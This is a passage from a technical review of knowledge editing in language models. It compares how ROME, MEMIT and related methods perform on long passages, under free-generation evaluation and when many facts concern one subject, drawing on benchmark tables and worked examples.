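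$$\eta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{sign}\Big(P_{h+\delta_i}[Y_i \mid X_i] - \max_{Y' \neq Y_i} P_{h+\delta_i}[Y' \mid X_i]\Big)$$

Here $h$ is the original hidden state and $\delta_i$ is the change to it that maximizes the probability of $Y_i$. Each term is 1 if $Y_i$ becomes more probable than every other output and −1 otherwise. An average of 1 means every edit succeeded, and an average of 0 means half did.

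By definition, a one-vector edit can succeed only when the best available vector makes the target the model's most probable output. The formula for this condition has no term for the passage's length, the vector's dimension or the permitted size of the change, so it cannot show that success must fall as passages get longer. To prove such a limit, Jiang and colleagues would have to show that no suitable vector exists for long targets.

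Their experiments do not fill this gap, because MEMIT runs a short search with a cap on the result and then writes the vector only approximately. A failed edit therefore doesn't show that no better vector existed. Later work has still treated the barrier as a limit on capacity. In *AnyEdit++*, Tian, He and colleagues (2026) cite Jiang and colleagues for the claim that a complex narrative often exceeds what a model can encode in one vector. Fu and colleagues describe "severe capacity bottlenecks".

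### How much text one vector can hold

UnKE is the most relevant counterexample. It searches for one new hidden state at the last token of the prompt, at layer 7, and then trains that layer to produce it. UnKE uses the passage only during the search. The training step uses the resulting vector, along with terms that keep other hidden states unchanged, so everything the edited weights contain about the passage must have come through that one vector.

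After these edits, LLaMA2-7B-Chat reproduced UnKEBench passages almost word for word when generating freely. Its average ROUGE-L score was 98.7. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and identical texts score 100. When Deng and colleagues trained only the MLP part of the layer, the score was still 93.2, so editing an MLP layer does not by itself explain why ROME and MEMIT fail. Recall was weaker when the questions were reworded, and the full method scored 77.7.

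In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a single vector can hold. They placed one trainable vector in front of a text, kept the model's weights frozen, and optimized the vector until the model could predict the text or 5,000 steps had passed. Using 50 texts per length, they looked for the greatest length at which the model predicted more than 99% of tokens correctly.

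| Model | Extracts from books | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 128 | 141 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

Llama-3.1-8B also reached 1,568 tokens on fan fiction published after October 2024, so reaching that length cannot have depended on having memorized the books in training. The limit was set by the amount of information in a text, measured by the model's uncertainty about it beforehand, rather than by its length. A 200-token passage is about an eighth of the longest book extract that Llama-3.1-8B could store and a quarter of the longest random sequence.

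These figures come from teacher forcing. A 1,568-token text can pass the 99% threshold with 15 wrong tokens, any of which could divert the model in free generation. The vector also enters before the first layer, while ROME and MEMIT intervene in the middle of the model. UnKE intervenes in the middle and tests free generation, but only on shorter texts.

Capacity may still matter in older models. The results for Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B are below 200 tokens, and Kuratov and colleagues found a limit of 128 tokens for OPT-1.3B. They did not test GPT-2 XL, an older model of similar size. Lack of room in the vector is an unlikely explanation for Llama 3, the model family in which Jiang and colleagues ran their diagnostic tests.

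### Position, size, precision and distance

If a suitable vector exists, ROME and MEMIT either fail to find it or fail to make the edited weights produce it. The token position they edit could affect both steps. The model has processed the whole question only at the last prompt token. Tian and colleagues use a gradient analysis to argue that the hidden state immediately before a token influences it more strongly than distant ones do, and they illustrate this with one selected example.

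Jiang and colleagues also applied MEMIT's update just before each 40-token chunk of a passage, which raised ROUGE-L on UnKEBench from 30.5 to 93.0 in Llama3-8B-Instruct. MEMIT's formula can therefore write useful vectors away from the subject, despite its poor results on KEBench. But both the position and the amount of text per vector changed in this comparison, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

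The chunked version may also have changed the permitted size of the edit. It let the added vector grow to four times the length of the original hidden state. Jiang and colleagues say the methods they compared it with kept their original settings, and MEMIT's original limit in GPT-J was three quarters of the hidden state's length. A limit large enough for one new word could be too small for a paragraph, and 20 or 25 search steps may be too few. Raising the limit and running more steps, while still using a single vector at the subject, would test this.

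Imprecise writing is a plausible cause of MEMIT's failures, but it cannot be the only problem, because ROME also fails even though it stores its vector exactly for the averaged key. On UnKEBench, ROME's ROUGE-L score was slightly higher than MEMIT's in LLaMA2-7B-Chat (45.1 versus 41.0) but lower in Llama3-8B-Instruct (23.7 versus 30.5). Still, long targets seem sensitive to small disturbances. UnKE's training normally keeps the hidden states of the earlier prompt tokens fixed. When Deng and colleagues removed that constraint, the answer's similarity in meaning to the passage fell from 99.6 to 21.2.

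Kuratov and colleagues found another sign of this sensitivity. They trained several vectors that each reproduced the same 64-token text perfectly, then blended them in pairs. Every path they examined between two of these vectors included blends that produced errors. But the two vectors were often far apart, so the test doesn't show how far a vector can move from one solution before errors appear. A more direct test for ROME and MEMIT would insert the optimized vector during generation without changing any weights. If the model then produced the passage correctly, the loss would have to come from the step that writes the vector into the weights.

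Weak influence on distant tokens is harder to isolate as a cause. Jiang and colleagues found that AnyEdit also got worse when they made its chunks too long, but a longer chunk gives each vector more text to encode and also puts some of that text farther from the edited position. UnKE controls a passage of about 85 words from one position, so distance alone does not prevent an edit from working at that length. UnKE also did worse on longer targets from EditEverything, where texts run up to 458 tokens.

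## What edited models write when they generate freely

Many published success rates for ROME and MEMIT come from a test in which the tester supplies the earlier words of the correct answer and cuts the output off at the right length. When the model writes freely, as it does for users, success rates fall even for short facts, and answers based on a passage edited into the model get most of its details wrong.

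### Teacher forcing and free generation

Suppose the question is $x$ and the correct answer has the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$. With teacher forcing, the model's prediction for token $j$ is

$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_v P(v \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

and in free generation, if the model always picks its most probable token, it is

$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_v P(v \mid x,\, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{j-1})$$

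The second formula differs only in using the model's own earlier tokens. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that testers who use teacher forcing append the correct answer to the question and run the model once to get all the predictions. The score is usually the share of positions at which $\hat{y}_j = y_j$.

An edit might be intended to make a model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom Grete Stern married. Under teacher forcing, the tester supplies "Horacio" even if the model's first prediction is "Juan", and "Coppola" is then easy to predict. If each name is one token, the edit scores 50%, although the model might have named a different man when generating freely. Teacher forcing and free generation give the same prediction for a one-token answer, so the difference between them matters more as answers get longer. Teacher forcing also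 fixes the length of the output, which hides anything the model would have written after the answer.

### Ordinary questions under realistic conditions

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much these conditions inflate the results. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA). GPT-4 identified each question's subject, which ROME and MEMIT need, and wrote a paraphrase of the question. For each model, the researchers used only the questions it had answered incorrectly, more than 10,000 in every case, and restored the model after each edit.

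The edits were scored in two ways. The usual test presents the bare question, applies teacher forcing, cuts the output to the length of the correct answer and counts matching tokens. The realistic test puts a short instruction before the question and lets the model generate until it produces a stop signal, such as a full stop or a new line. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether the answer is correct. The table gives success rates in percent on the original questions. The ROME rows are for R-ROME, the more stable variant.

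| Model and editor | zsRE, usual | zsRE, realistic | CounterFact, usual | CounterFact, realistic | QAEdit, usual | QAEdit, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME | 96.4 | 74.1 | 99.6 | 83.6 | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, MEMIT | 95.0 | 68.5 | 99.7 | 79.7 | 92.9 | 55.2 |
| Mistral-7b, ROME | 75.7 | 60.8 | 96.5 | 86.6 | 84.5 | 55.5 |
| Mistral-7b, MEMIT | 86.8 | 70.7 | 96.2 | 88.7 | 85.0 | 56.3 |
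| Llama-3-8b, ROME | 99.6 | 82.0 | 99.9 | 87.7 | 98.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3-8b, MEMIT | 98.2 | 80.3 | 99.8 | 88.2 | 96.7 | 64.9 |

ROME and MEMIT held up better than most of the six editors in the study. On reworded QAEdit questions, ROME scored between 41.1% and 57.0% in the realistic test, and MEMIT scored between 45.0% and 56.6%. The average success rate on QAEdit across all editors and models fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate codebook instead of the weights, fell from at least 98% to below 2%.

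To find the cause of the drop, Yang and colleagues took 3,000 QAEdit questions and changed the test conditions for Llama-3-8b. Arranged so that each row adds one change to the row above, their results are:

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Instruction added before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Free generation instead of teacher forcing | 85.1 | 78.6 |
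| GPT-4o-mini judges the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Output runs until a stop signal | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by 7.9 points and MEMIT's by 12.1, but the stopping rule lowered them by 22.7 and 17.5. Without the instruction, the stopping rule lowered scores even more, and ROME's fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. The scores in the final row are well below the 69.1% and 64.9% that the same model reached in the main test, so the table is more useful for comparing the steps than for its absolute scores.

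Stopping matters because text after the answer can make a correct answer count as wrong. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name and then repeated it. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Under its instructions, GPT-4o-mini marks a repeated answer as incorrect, so some of the recorded failures did contain the new fact. Those answers would still annoy a user, but the edit had stored the intended fact. It is also hard to say how much of the loss the edits caused without knowing how often the unedited model keeps writing past its answer.

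*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that this problem is worse because most editing datasets have targets of fewer than five tokens, while tests with an AI judge often allow up to 512 tokens of output.

Later work has adopted parts of the stricter test. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure. *HoReN* (2026) also lets the model continue from its own tokens, but stops it at the length of the target and compares the output with the target token by token. The cutoff hides repetition and false additions. The comparison can also be too strict, because one extra word at the start moves every later token out of position.

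An edited model may give the exact new answer because it learned a shortcut. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on questions that meant the opposite of the statement used for the edit, so the new answer should rarely have appeared. It appeared so often that the paper attributed most of the apparent success to shortcuts. An edit that only ties the new answer to the subject's name would produce this result.

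### Correcting mistakes the model really makes

A high score after an edit is weak evidence that the edit worked if the model could already answer the questions correctly. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that unedited Llama2-7B correctly answered 37.5% of the questions in zsRE, and 47.4% and 61.4% of those in two other common datasets. After ROME or MEMIT edits, it scored between 94.7% and 97.4% on all three.

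Their own benchmark, HalluEditBench, contains only questions that the model in question got wrong. They collected 143,557 triples from Wikidata, covering 26 topics in 9 domains, and removed those with more than one possible answer. They then turned the rest into questions and kept the ones that Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B or Mistral-v0.3-7B answered incorrectly. This gave more than 12,000 errors per model, from which they sampled about 2,000 each, over 6,000 in total. GPT-4o wrote the test questions. For an edit that updates OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki, they include:

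| Measure | Test after the edit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Who is the Chief Scientist of OpenAI? | Jakub Pachocki |
| Generalization | Is Ilya Sutskever the Chief Scientist of OpenAI? | No |
| Portability | Where was the Chief Scientist of OpenAI born? | Poland |
| Locality | Who is the CEO of OpenAI? | Same as before the edit |
| Robustness | The user objects to the answer, then asks if Pachocki holds the post | Yes |

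Every efficacy score starts at zero, so any correct answer reflects the edit. ROME generally corrected more errors than MEMIT. Both did better than two forms of fine-tuning but worse than a third, LoRA (which trains small added matrices), and worse than in-context editing and GRACE. MEMIT's efficacy was far below its near-perfect scores on the older datasets.

The results were worse on the other measures. The unedited model already answered some of the differently phrased questions correctly, and ROME and MEMIT raised this generalization score slightly at best. On portability, which requires up to six steps of reasoning, they mostly scored below the unedited model. Their locality was under 40% in Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. The locality questions are about the edited subject, so their prompts contain nearly the same key as the edit, which makes the test much harder than CounterFact's questions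 about neighbours. Any changed answer also lowers the locality score, even if the original answer was wrong.

In Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B, answers edited with ROME and MEMIT were almost as stable after ten rounds of objections as at the start, but in Llama2-7B they quickly became unstable. The correct reply was always "yes", however, so a model that editing had made more inclined to agree would also pass this robustness test.

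### How to score a paragraph

Teacher forcing is even less suitable for passages. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that the later parts of a new passage look easier to predict even before the model has learned anything from the edit, because the preceding text makes them plausible. A low error under teacher forcing may therefore reflect the context the tester supplied.

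UnKEBench avoids this by having the edited model write its answer freely. Deng and colleagues took its passages from ConflictQA, a dataset of texts that contradict what language models have learned. GPT-3.5 wrote a question about each passage, a rewording of that question, and short questions about the passage's details, with answers of at most 15 tokens. They used a second model to check that each question matched its passage and had GPT-3.5 rewrite those that did not.

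ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest word sequence it shares with the passage, regardless of which words are wrong. If the passage says "He served two terms on the city council", the false sentence "He served four terms on the city council" shares seven of its eight words and scores 87.5. "Rankin was twice elected to the city council" is close in meaning but scores only 37.5, because it shares only "the city council".

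BERTScore is meant to capture meaning. It usually compares the vectors of individual tokens, but Deng and colleagues use the name for the similarity between two vectors that each represent a whole text. Two biographies of the same politician can score high on this measure even if they disagree on every date and office.

FactScore originally meant splitting a model's own text into separate claims and checking each one. UnKEBench uses the name for the accuracy of the edited model's answers to the short questions. This tests whether the model can use the passage's facts in other contexts, but it does not penalize false statements, such as invented details, in the long answer.

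### ROME and MEMIT on UnKEBench

Deng and colleagues edited LLaMA2-7B-Chat with one passage at a time. For comparison, they also gave the unedited model each passage in its prompt.

| Method | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 45.1 | 76.5 | 24.4 |
| MEMIT | 41.0 | 75.9 | 26.4 |
| Passage in the prompt | 39.4 | 86.8 | 94.6 |

With the passage in the prompt, the model answered nearly all the detailed questions correctly, so most of them can be answered from the text. After a ROME or MEMIT edit, it answered about a quarter correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been guesses, but Deng and colleagues do not give a FactScore for the unedited model, so there is no baseline to check this against. They compare the prompt method to cheating because it turns the task into reading comprehension, but its score still shows how well a model can do when given the passage.

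The same comparison shows a weakness of ROUGE-L, which ranks the prompt method below both editors. Copying a passage is also a separate ability from answering questions about it. UnKE reproduces the passages almost word for word, but its FactScore was only 42.5.

Three annotators rated answers to 36 questions per method on a scale from 1 to 5. For correctness, ROME averaged 3.39 and MEMIT 3.25, compared with 4.78 for UnKE. These ratings are more favorable than the FactScores, perhaps because the annotators gave credit for answers with the right topic and some wrong details. Agreement between the annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

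Deng and colleagues report correlations above 0.9 between the human ratings and every automatic score on the original questions. The p-values match a calculation with only five data points, one for each editing method. Two of those methods, both forms of fine-tuning, had nearly destroyed the model's answers, and UnKE was almost perfect, so any reasonable measure would produce a high correlation. The correlations are therefore little evidence that the automatic scores agree with human ratings on outputs of intermediate quality. For example, ROME scores higher than MEMIT on ROUGE-L and human-rated correctness but lower on FactScore.

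Jiang and colleagues ran UnKEBench on two newer models and included the unedited versions:

| Method | Llama3-8B-Instruct, ROUGE-L | Llama3-8B-Instruct, BERTScore | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ROUGE-L | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 23.7 | 63.2 | 25.9 | 64.2 |
| ROME | 23.7 | 72.2 | 31.5 | 74.7 |
| MEMIT | 30.5 | 76.2 | 38.0 | 78.0 |

The unedited Llama model had never been given the passage, but its answers still had a BERTScore of 63. The question names the person and often the topic, so almost any fluent answer will resemble the passage. A score of 72 after editing therefore doesn't mean that the model learned most of the passage. ROME gained 24% of the 36.8 points between the unedited model and a perfect score, and MEMIT gained 35%. On ROUGE-L, they gained 0.1% and 9% of the corresponding gap.

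ROME raised BERTScore by nine points but left ROUGE-L unchanged, which suggests that the edit moved the answers towards the right topic without adding much of the passage's wording. ROME did better on the AKEW passages built from CounterFact facts, where it raised the Llama model's ROUGE-L from 15.7 to 25.9, compared with 32.2 for MEMIT.

### Long answers after a short edit

Long answers can also go wrong when an edit changes only one fact. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for this called LEME. After each edit, the model writes one text about the edited subject and another about a closely related entity. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the second text is about the Champ de Mars, the park beside the tower. The prompts list properties that each text should cover, such as a person's occupation or place of burial, so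 the researchers can check whether other facts have changed.

The researchers assess the texts in two ways. The first is a survey of nine questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. It covers whether the texts reflect the edit, keep facts that were true before, contradict themselves or each other, stay on topic, and read naturally. Graduate students rated 72 texts. One third came from unedited Llama-2-7b-chat, one third came from the same model after ROME edits, and the researchers wrote the rest as if the edits were true. The human texts scored highest throughout. The unedited model scored above ROME on almost everything except reflecting the edit and staying on topic.

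The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.34 overall, even after the researchers had replaced surveys that were of poor quality or had very low agreement. It was 0.55 for whether the texts reflected the edit, 0.21 for whether they kept old facts, and close to zero for contradictions, so the contradiction ratings carry little information.

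To rate more texts, Rosati and colleagues trained a smaller language model, DeBERTaV3, on 7,164 ratings by GPT-4. Its agreement with the human raters was 0.45, which rose to 0.62 when they added human ratings to the training data. Agreement was highest on whether a text reflected the edit (0.78), moderate on old facts (0.45) and poor on contradictions (0.12 within a text).

The second method uses a classifier that reads a text and a claim and decides whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Four of the researchers labelled 726 pairs of texts and claims, with an agreement of about 0.65. A DeBERTaV3 model trained on most of these labels matched the remaining labels 85% of the time, with an alpha of 0.80, which makes it more reliable than the survey.

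The table shows the automatic survey ratings for Llama-2-7b-chat after 300 edits from CounterFact and zsRE.

| Method | Subject text reflects edit | Subject text keeps old facts | Related text keeps old facts | The two texts agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| IKE (edit in the prompt) | 4.7 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
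| ROME | 5.4 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

ROME and MEMIT were best at getting the new fact into the text, but their texts also lost more of the old facts, an effect the researchers call factual drift. The classifier also flagged more contradictions of previously true statements in ROME and MEMIT texts than in those of the other methods. In the survey ratings for this model, fine-tuning caused about as much drift as ROME and MEMIT.

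Some of this drift comes from using false edits. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, several other facts about it would also have to change. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this, and their results for each dataset suggest that it matters. With false edits from CounterFact, the rating for old facts in the related text fell from 5.8 to 3.9 for both ROME and MEMIT. With true edits from zsRE, it rose slightly, from 4.1 to 4.5 for ROME and 4.2 for MEMIT. False edits are not the whole explanation, though, because the texts about the edited subject lost old facts even after true edits, with ratings of 2.4 and 2.5 compared with 3.2 for the unedited model.

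Scores on the usual short tests correlated only weakly with ratings of these long texts. Efficacy had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with whether the text reflected the edit, and no short test had a correlation above 0.17 with any survey question. For keeping old facts and avoiding contradictions within a text, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.05. Noisy ratings lower such figures, as does a lack of variation in the test scores. On Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME passed 97% to 98% of the short efficacy tests, and a test that nearly every edit passes cannot predict which edits will produce a good paragraph.

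Rosati and colleagues also checked the ROME paper's text measure, which compares generated text with Wikipedia articles. Its correlation with human ratings of factual consistency was 0.06, compared with 0.46 for ROUGE and 0.41 for BERTScore.

### Sorting the errors

The outputs these papers print contain three recurring errors: the old fact comes back, the model invents details, or the edit changes facts that should have stayed the same. Rosati and colleagues picked their examples mainly from the 200 lowest-rated texts in their sample, so these examples show what goes wrong but not how often.

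An edited model can state the new fact and then revert to the old one. After a MEMIT edit that made Nintendo the creator of the iPod, Llama-2-7b-chat first credited Nintendo, then described the iPod in the next sentence as "developed by Apple Inc. in 2001".

*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) reproduced this pattern in an unedited model. The researchers forced the model to begin its answer with the new fact, then let it continue freely. The text that followed denied the new fact and returned to the old one. This simulates an edit that affects only the first words. A ROME or MEMIT edit can keep influencing later words through attention, so the experiment shows what happens without that influence but doesn't show that every edit lacks it.

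An edited model can return to the original answer only if it had learned that answer before the edit. By Rosati and colleagues' test, Llama-2-7b-chat had learned the original fact for just 18% of their CounterFact edits, and GPT-J for 8%. For the other edits, a model that stops using the new fact can only produce a guess.

In Deng and colleagues' example from UnKEBench, the edited model's output consists mostly of invented details. The passage describes Charles Strachey as the Liberal MP for Nottingham from 1868 to 1874, a supporter of social reform and workers' rights, a Queen's Counsel and a justice of the peace. The question is about his main contributions to British politics and law in the 19th century.

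After a ROME edit, LLaMA2-7B-Chat called Strachey a politician and lawyer, then credited him with a key role in passing the Reform Act of 1832, 36 years before he entered parliament according to the passage. After a MEMIT edit, the model gave his dates as 1796 to 1867, yet said he was instrumental in an act of 1870. Neither answer mentions Nottingham, the Liberal Party or his legal offices. Deng and colleagues say the edits captured a few key points, such as politics and parliamentary reform. But the question already mentions politics and law, and the passage mentions social reform, not parliamentary reform. Hardly anything in the printed extracts could only have come from the passage. Both answers would still earn some BERTScore credit because they are about a 19th-century British politician and lawyer.

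An edit can also change other facts about the same subject. After a MEMIT edit changed the birthplace of the French writer Paul Guimard to Russia, Llama-2-7b-chat described him as a cosplayer born in 1985. When the model wrote about a related subject, the writer Benoîte Groult, it still mentioned Guimard as one of her literary friends, as if two people shared his name.

In another case the edit spread to a different person. After a MEMIT edit moved the actress Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland, GPT-J also wrote that her teacher Denis d'Inès came from Krakow. The update formula allows this if the two names have similar keys. The prompt could also cause it, because LEME's prompts for related entities can ask about their relationship to the edited subject, and naming that subject would activate the edit.

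Such a change is an error if it doesn't follow from the edit. After a MEMIT edit placed Milan in Japan, Llama-2-7b-chat called it "the capital and largest city of Japan" and then described the government of Tokyo. A Milan in Japan would be under the Japanese parliament, but the edit doesn't imply that Milan is the capital or is named Tokyo.

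## Splitting a passage into separate facts before editing

One way to store a passage with ROME or MEMIT is to extract triples from it and write each one as a separate edit. Extraction drops some of the passage's content, and it produces many facts about one subject, which both methods handle badly.

### What extraction leaves out

Consider this invented biography:

> Tomas Lind built pianos in Oslo until his workshop burned down in 1931. Because of the fire, he moved to Leeds and taught music. He returned to Oslo twenty years later and opened a museum there.

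A program that works through the text sentence by sentence might produce these triples:

| Sentence | Triples | Lost information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (Tomas Lind, built, pianos), (his workshop, burned down in, 1931) | Whose workshop it was, and that the fire ended his work in Oslo |
| 2 | (he, moved to, Leeds), (he, taught, music) | Who "he" is, and why he moved |
| 3 | (he, returned to, Oslo), (he, opened, a museum) | When he returned, where the museum is, and that Leeds came before the return |

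The phrase "twenty years later" has no meaning without the earlier sentences, so the extractor drops it. The pronouns are also a problem, because the key for "he" probably resembles the keys for "he" in many other texts, and an edit there could affect sentences about other men.

A more careful extractor can replace "he" with the name and use longer relations, such as (Tomas Lind, moved to Leeds because of, a fire), but each repair adds another triple about Tomas Lind. *DocTER* (2023), a benchmark for editing with documents, reports that language models extract better triples than tools that split the text into sentences. Still, 12.88% of the language-model pipeline's triples were ambiguous.

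Zhou and colleagues tried a simpler split, training models on each sentence of a passage as a separate text. Recall improved slightly for facts late in the passage but fell considerably for facts at the beginning. They suggest that the models could no longer tell what "he" or "it" referred to. That doesn't explain the pattern well, since the first sentence usually names the subject and should suffer least.

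### ROME and MEMIT on extracted triples

In the AKEW benchmark, Wu and colleagues present each update in three forms: a single triple, a passage containing the same fact, and all the triples that ChatGPT extracts from the passage. The main test covers the same fact for all three forms. ChatGPT wrote the passages for 975 false facts from CounterFact and 436 from MQuAKE-CF, a dataset for multi-step questions. A third dataset, WikiUpdate, has 1,067 real changes since April 2021, with passages from Wikipedia. ChatGPT extracts an average of 6.2 triples per passage in the first two datasets and 14.4 in WikiUpdate.

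Wu and colleagues could run ROME and MEMIT only on the triples. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded with the single triple and with the extracted triples.

| Model and editor | CounterFact, single | CounterFact, extracted | MQuAKE-CF, single | MQuAKE-CF, extracted | WikiUpdate, single | WikiUpdate, extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 99.8 | 14.0 | 76.6 | 11.5 | 93.5 | 4.8 |
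| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 91.7 | 10.5 | 64.7 | 7.6 | 42.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.6 | 16.7 | 80.3 | 16.3 | 99.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.5 | 16.3 | 81.2 | 11.9 | 99.8 | 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 76.0 | 6.5 | 60.6 | 3.7 | 24.0 | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 80.2 | 10.4 | 63.8 | 3.4 | 56.0 | 0.4 |

To find out why, Wu and colleagues examined 100 CounterFact passages on which MEMIT had failed. They attributed 22% of the failures to the extraction. For example, one passage names the cable network History, but the extracted triple gives only "the network in 1974" as the place where the documentary series *Nova* premiered. In the other 78%, the triples contained the fact, but the edited model gave the old answer (19%) or an irrelevant one (59%). If those proportions hold for GPT-J, MEMIT would fail on about 65% of CounterFact passages even with perfect extraction.

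Some of the failures classed as editing errors may come from ambiguous wording. For one passage, the triple was that Aerosvit Airlines "was founded in" Paris. The edited model was then given the prompt "Aerosvit Airlines formed in", which either a year or a city could complete, and it answered "1992".

The direction of the triples may also matter, especially in WikiUpdate. In AKEW's example about Rishi Sunak, the test question is about the United Kingdom's head of government, but the extracted triples all have Sunak as their subject, so the edit would have to work in reverse. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower WikiUpdate scores to longer passages and more complicated triples, but do not count how many triples run in the wrong direction.

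Extracted triples also hurt the in-context editor IKE. With GPT-J on CounterFact, IKE succeeded on 89.6% of updates with the single triple, 74.2% with the passage and 47.1% with the extracted triples. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop from 74.2% to 47.1% to IKE retrieving the wrong triple, such as Sunak's date of birth for a question about the office. That drop therefore doesn't measure how much information the extraction lost.

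### Two facts with one key

Most of the triples from a biography share a subject and therefore a key. "Tomas Lind moved to" and "Tomas Lind taught" both give the key $k$, but the two facts need different values, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and a matrix can return only one output for a given key. MEMIT's least-squares formula adds the squared errors for the two facts, and their sum can be rewritten as

$$\|\hat{W}k - v_1\|^2 + \|\hat{W}k - v_2\|^2 = 2\,\Big\|\hat{W}k - \frac{v_1+v_2}{2}\Big\|^2 + \frac{1}{2}\|v_1 - v_2\|^2$$

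The last term doesn't depend on $\hat{W}$, so no choice of weights can remove it. The first term is smallest when the output is the midpoint between the two values.

The two-dimensional example from the earlier sections shows the result. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, $C_0 = \text{diag}(1, 4)$ and $k = (1, 1)$, and suppose that the target values are $(2, 0)$ for the first fact and $(2, 2)$ for the second. Because MEMIT also preserves old outputs, it moves the output 71% of the way from its current value, $(1, 1)$, to the midpoint of the targets, $(2, 1)$, which gives about $(1.71,\ 1)$. The edit moves the first coordinate, on which the facts agree, most of the way to its target but doesn't change the second, which distinguishes them.

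Each fact has less influence on the average as the number of facts grows. If $n$ facts need changes of equal length in perpendicular directions, the average contains only $1/n$ of each change. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients for different relations of one subject were close to perpendicular in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Gradients are not the final changes, but this suggests that different facts seldom change the value in the same direction.

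ROME has a different problem. It writes one fact at a time and stores each exactly, so a second edit with the same key replaces the first value. The first fact then survives only if the new value also produces it.

Slightly different keys help only a little. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, prove a bound that, for two exactly stored facts, reduces to

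$$\|v_1 - v_2\| \le \|\hat{W}\|\,\|k_1 - k_2\|$$

Here $\|\hat{W}\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If the keys are 0.1 apart and the values are 10 apart, the edited matrix must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 100.

### Measuring the clash

*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* tests this on S²RKE, a benchmark with 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject on average. It compares edits to one subject with the same number of edits to different subjects, repeating each test 30 times in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B. ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a variant of MEMIT, scored considerably lower when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and a method that edits individual neurons were hardly affected, though they were generally less effective even on edits to different subjects.

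The researchers also made series of edits in which the first and last edits either shared a subject or had different ones. The first fact scored much lower when the last edit had the same subject, which shows that later edits disturb earlier ones. When MEMIT wrote two facts about one subject into GPT-J, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1 and the first fact was often lost. This happened with both sequential and batch editing. The researchers do not propose a remedy.

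*MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) offers a possible remedy. The paper assigned 100 Wikidata facts with different relations either to 100 different people or all to "John Smith". When every fact was about John Smith, MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with two facts in a batch and fell below 50% with ten. It barely changed when the facts were about different people.

They also varied the distance between keys. Prompts such as "The name of the father of John Smith is" put the relation before the subject, so the relation can influence the key. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this word order raised the average distance between the keys for John Smith's facts from 0 to 10.5, compared with about 26 between keys for different people. Edits succeeded more often when the keys were farther apart, which supports the explanation that similar keys cause the failures.

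MEMIT-Merge groups the facts by subject and searches for one value that makes all of a subject's answers probable:

$$v = \arg\min_v \sum_j -\log P_v[o_j \mid s, r_j]$$

Here $s$ is the subject, and $r_j$ and $o_j$ are the relation and object of fact $j$. One value can work for several facts because the later layers also process the words that follow the subject, so "moved to" and "taught" can lead to different answers. The table shows efficacy in percent for batches of 100 facts.

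| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99 | 38 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99 | 31 | 67 |

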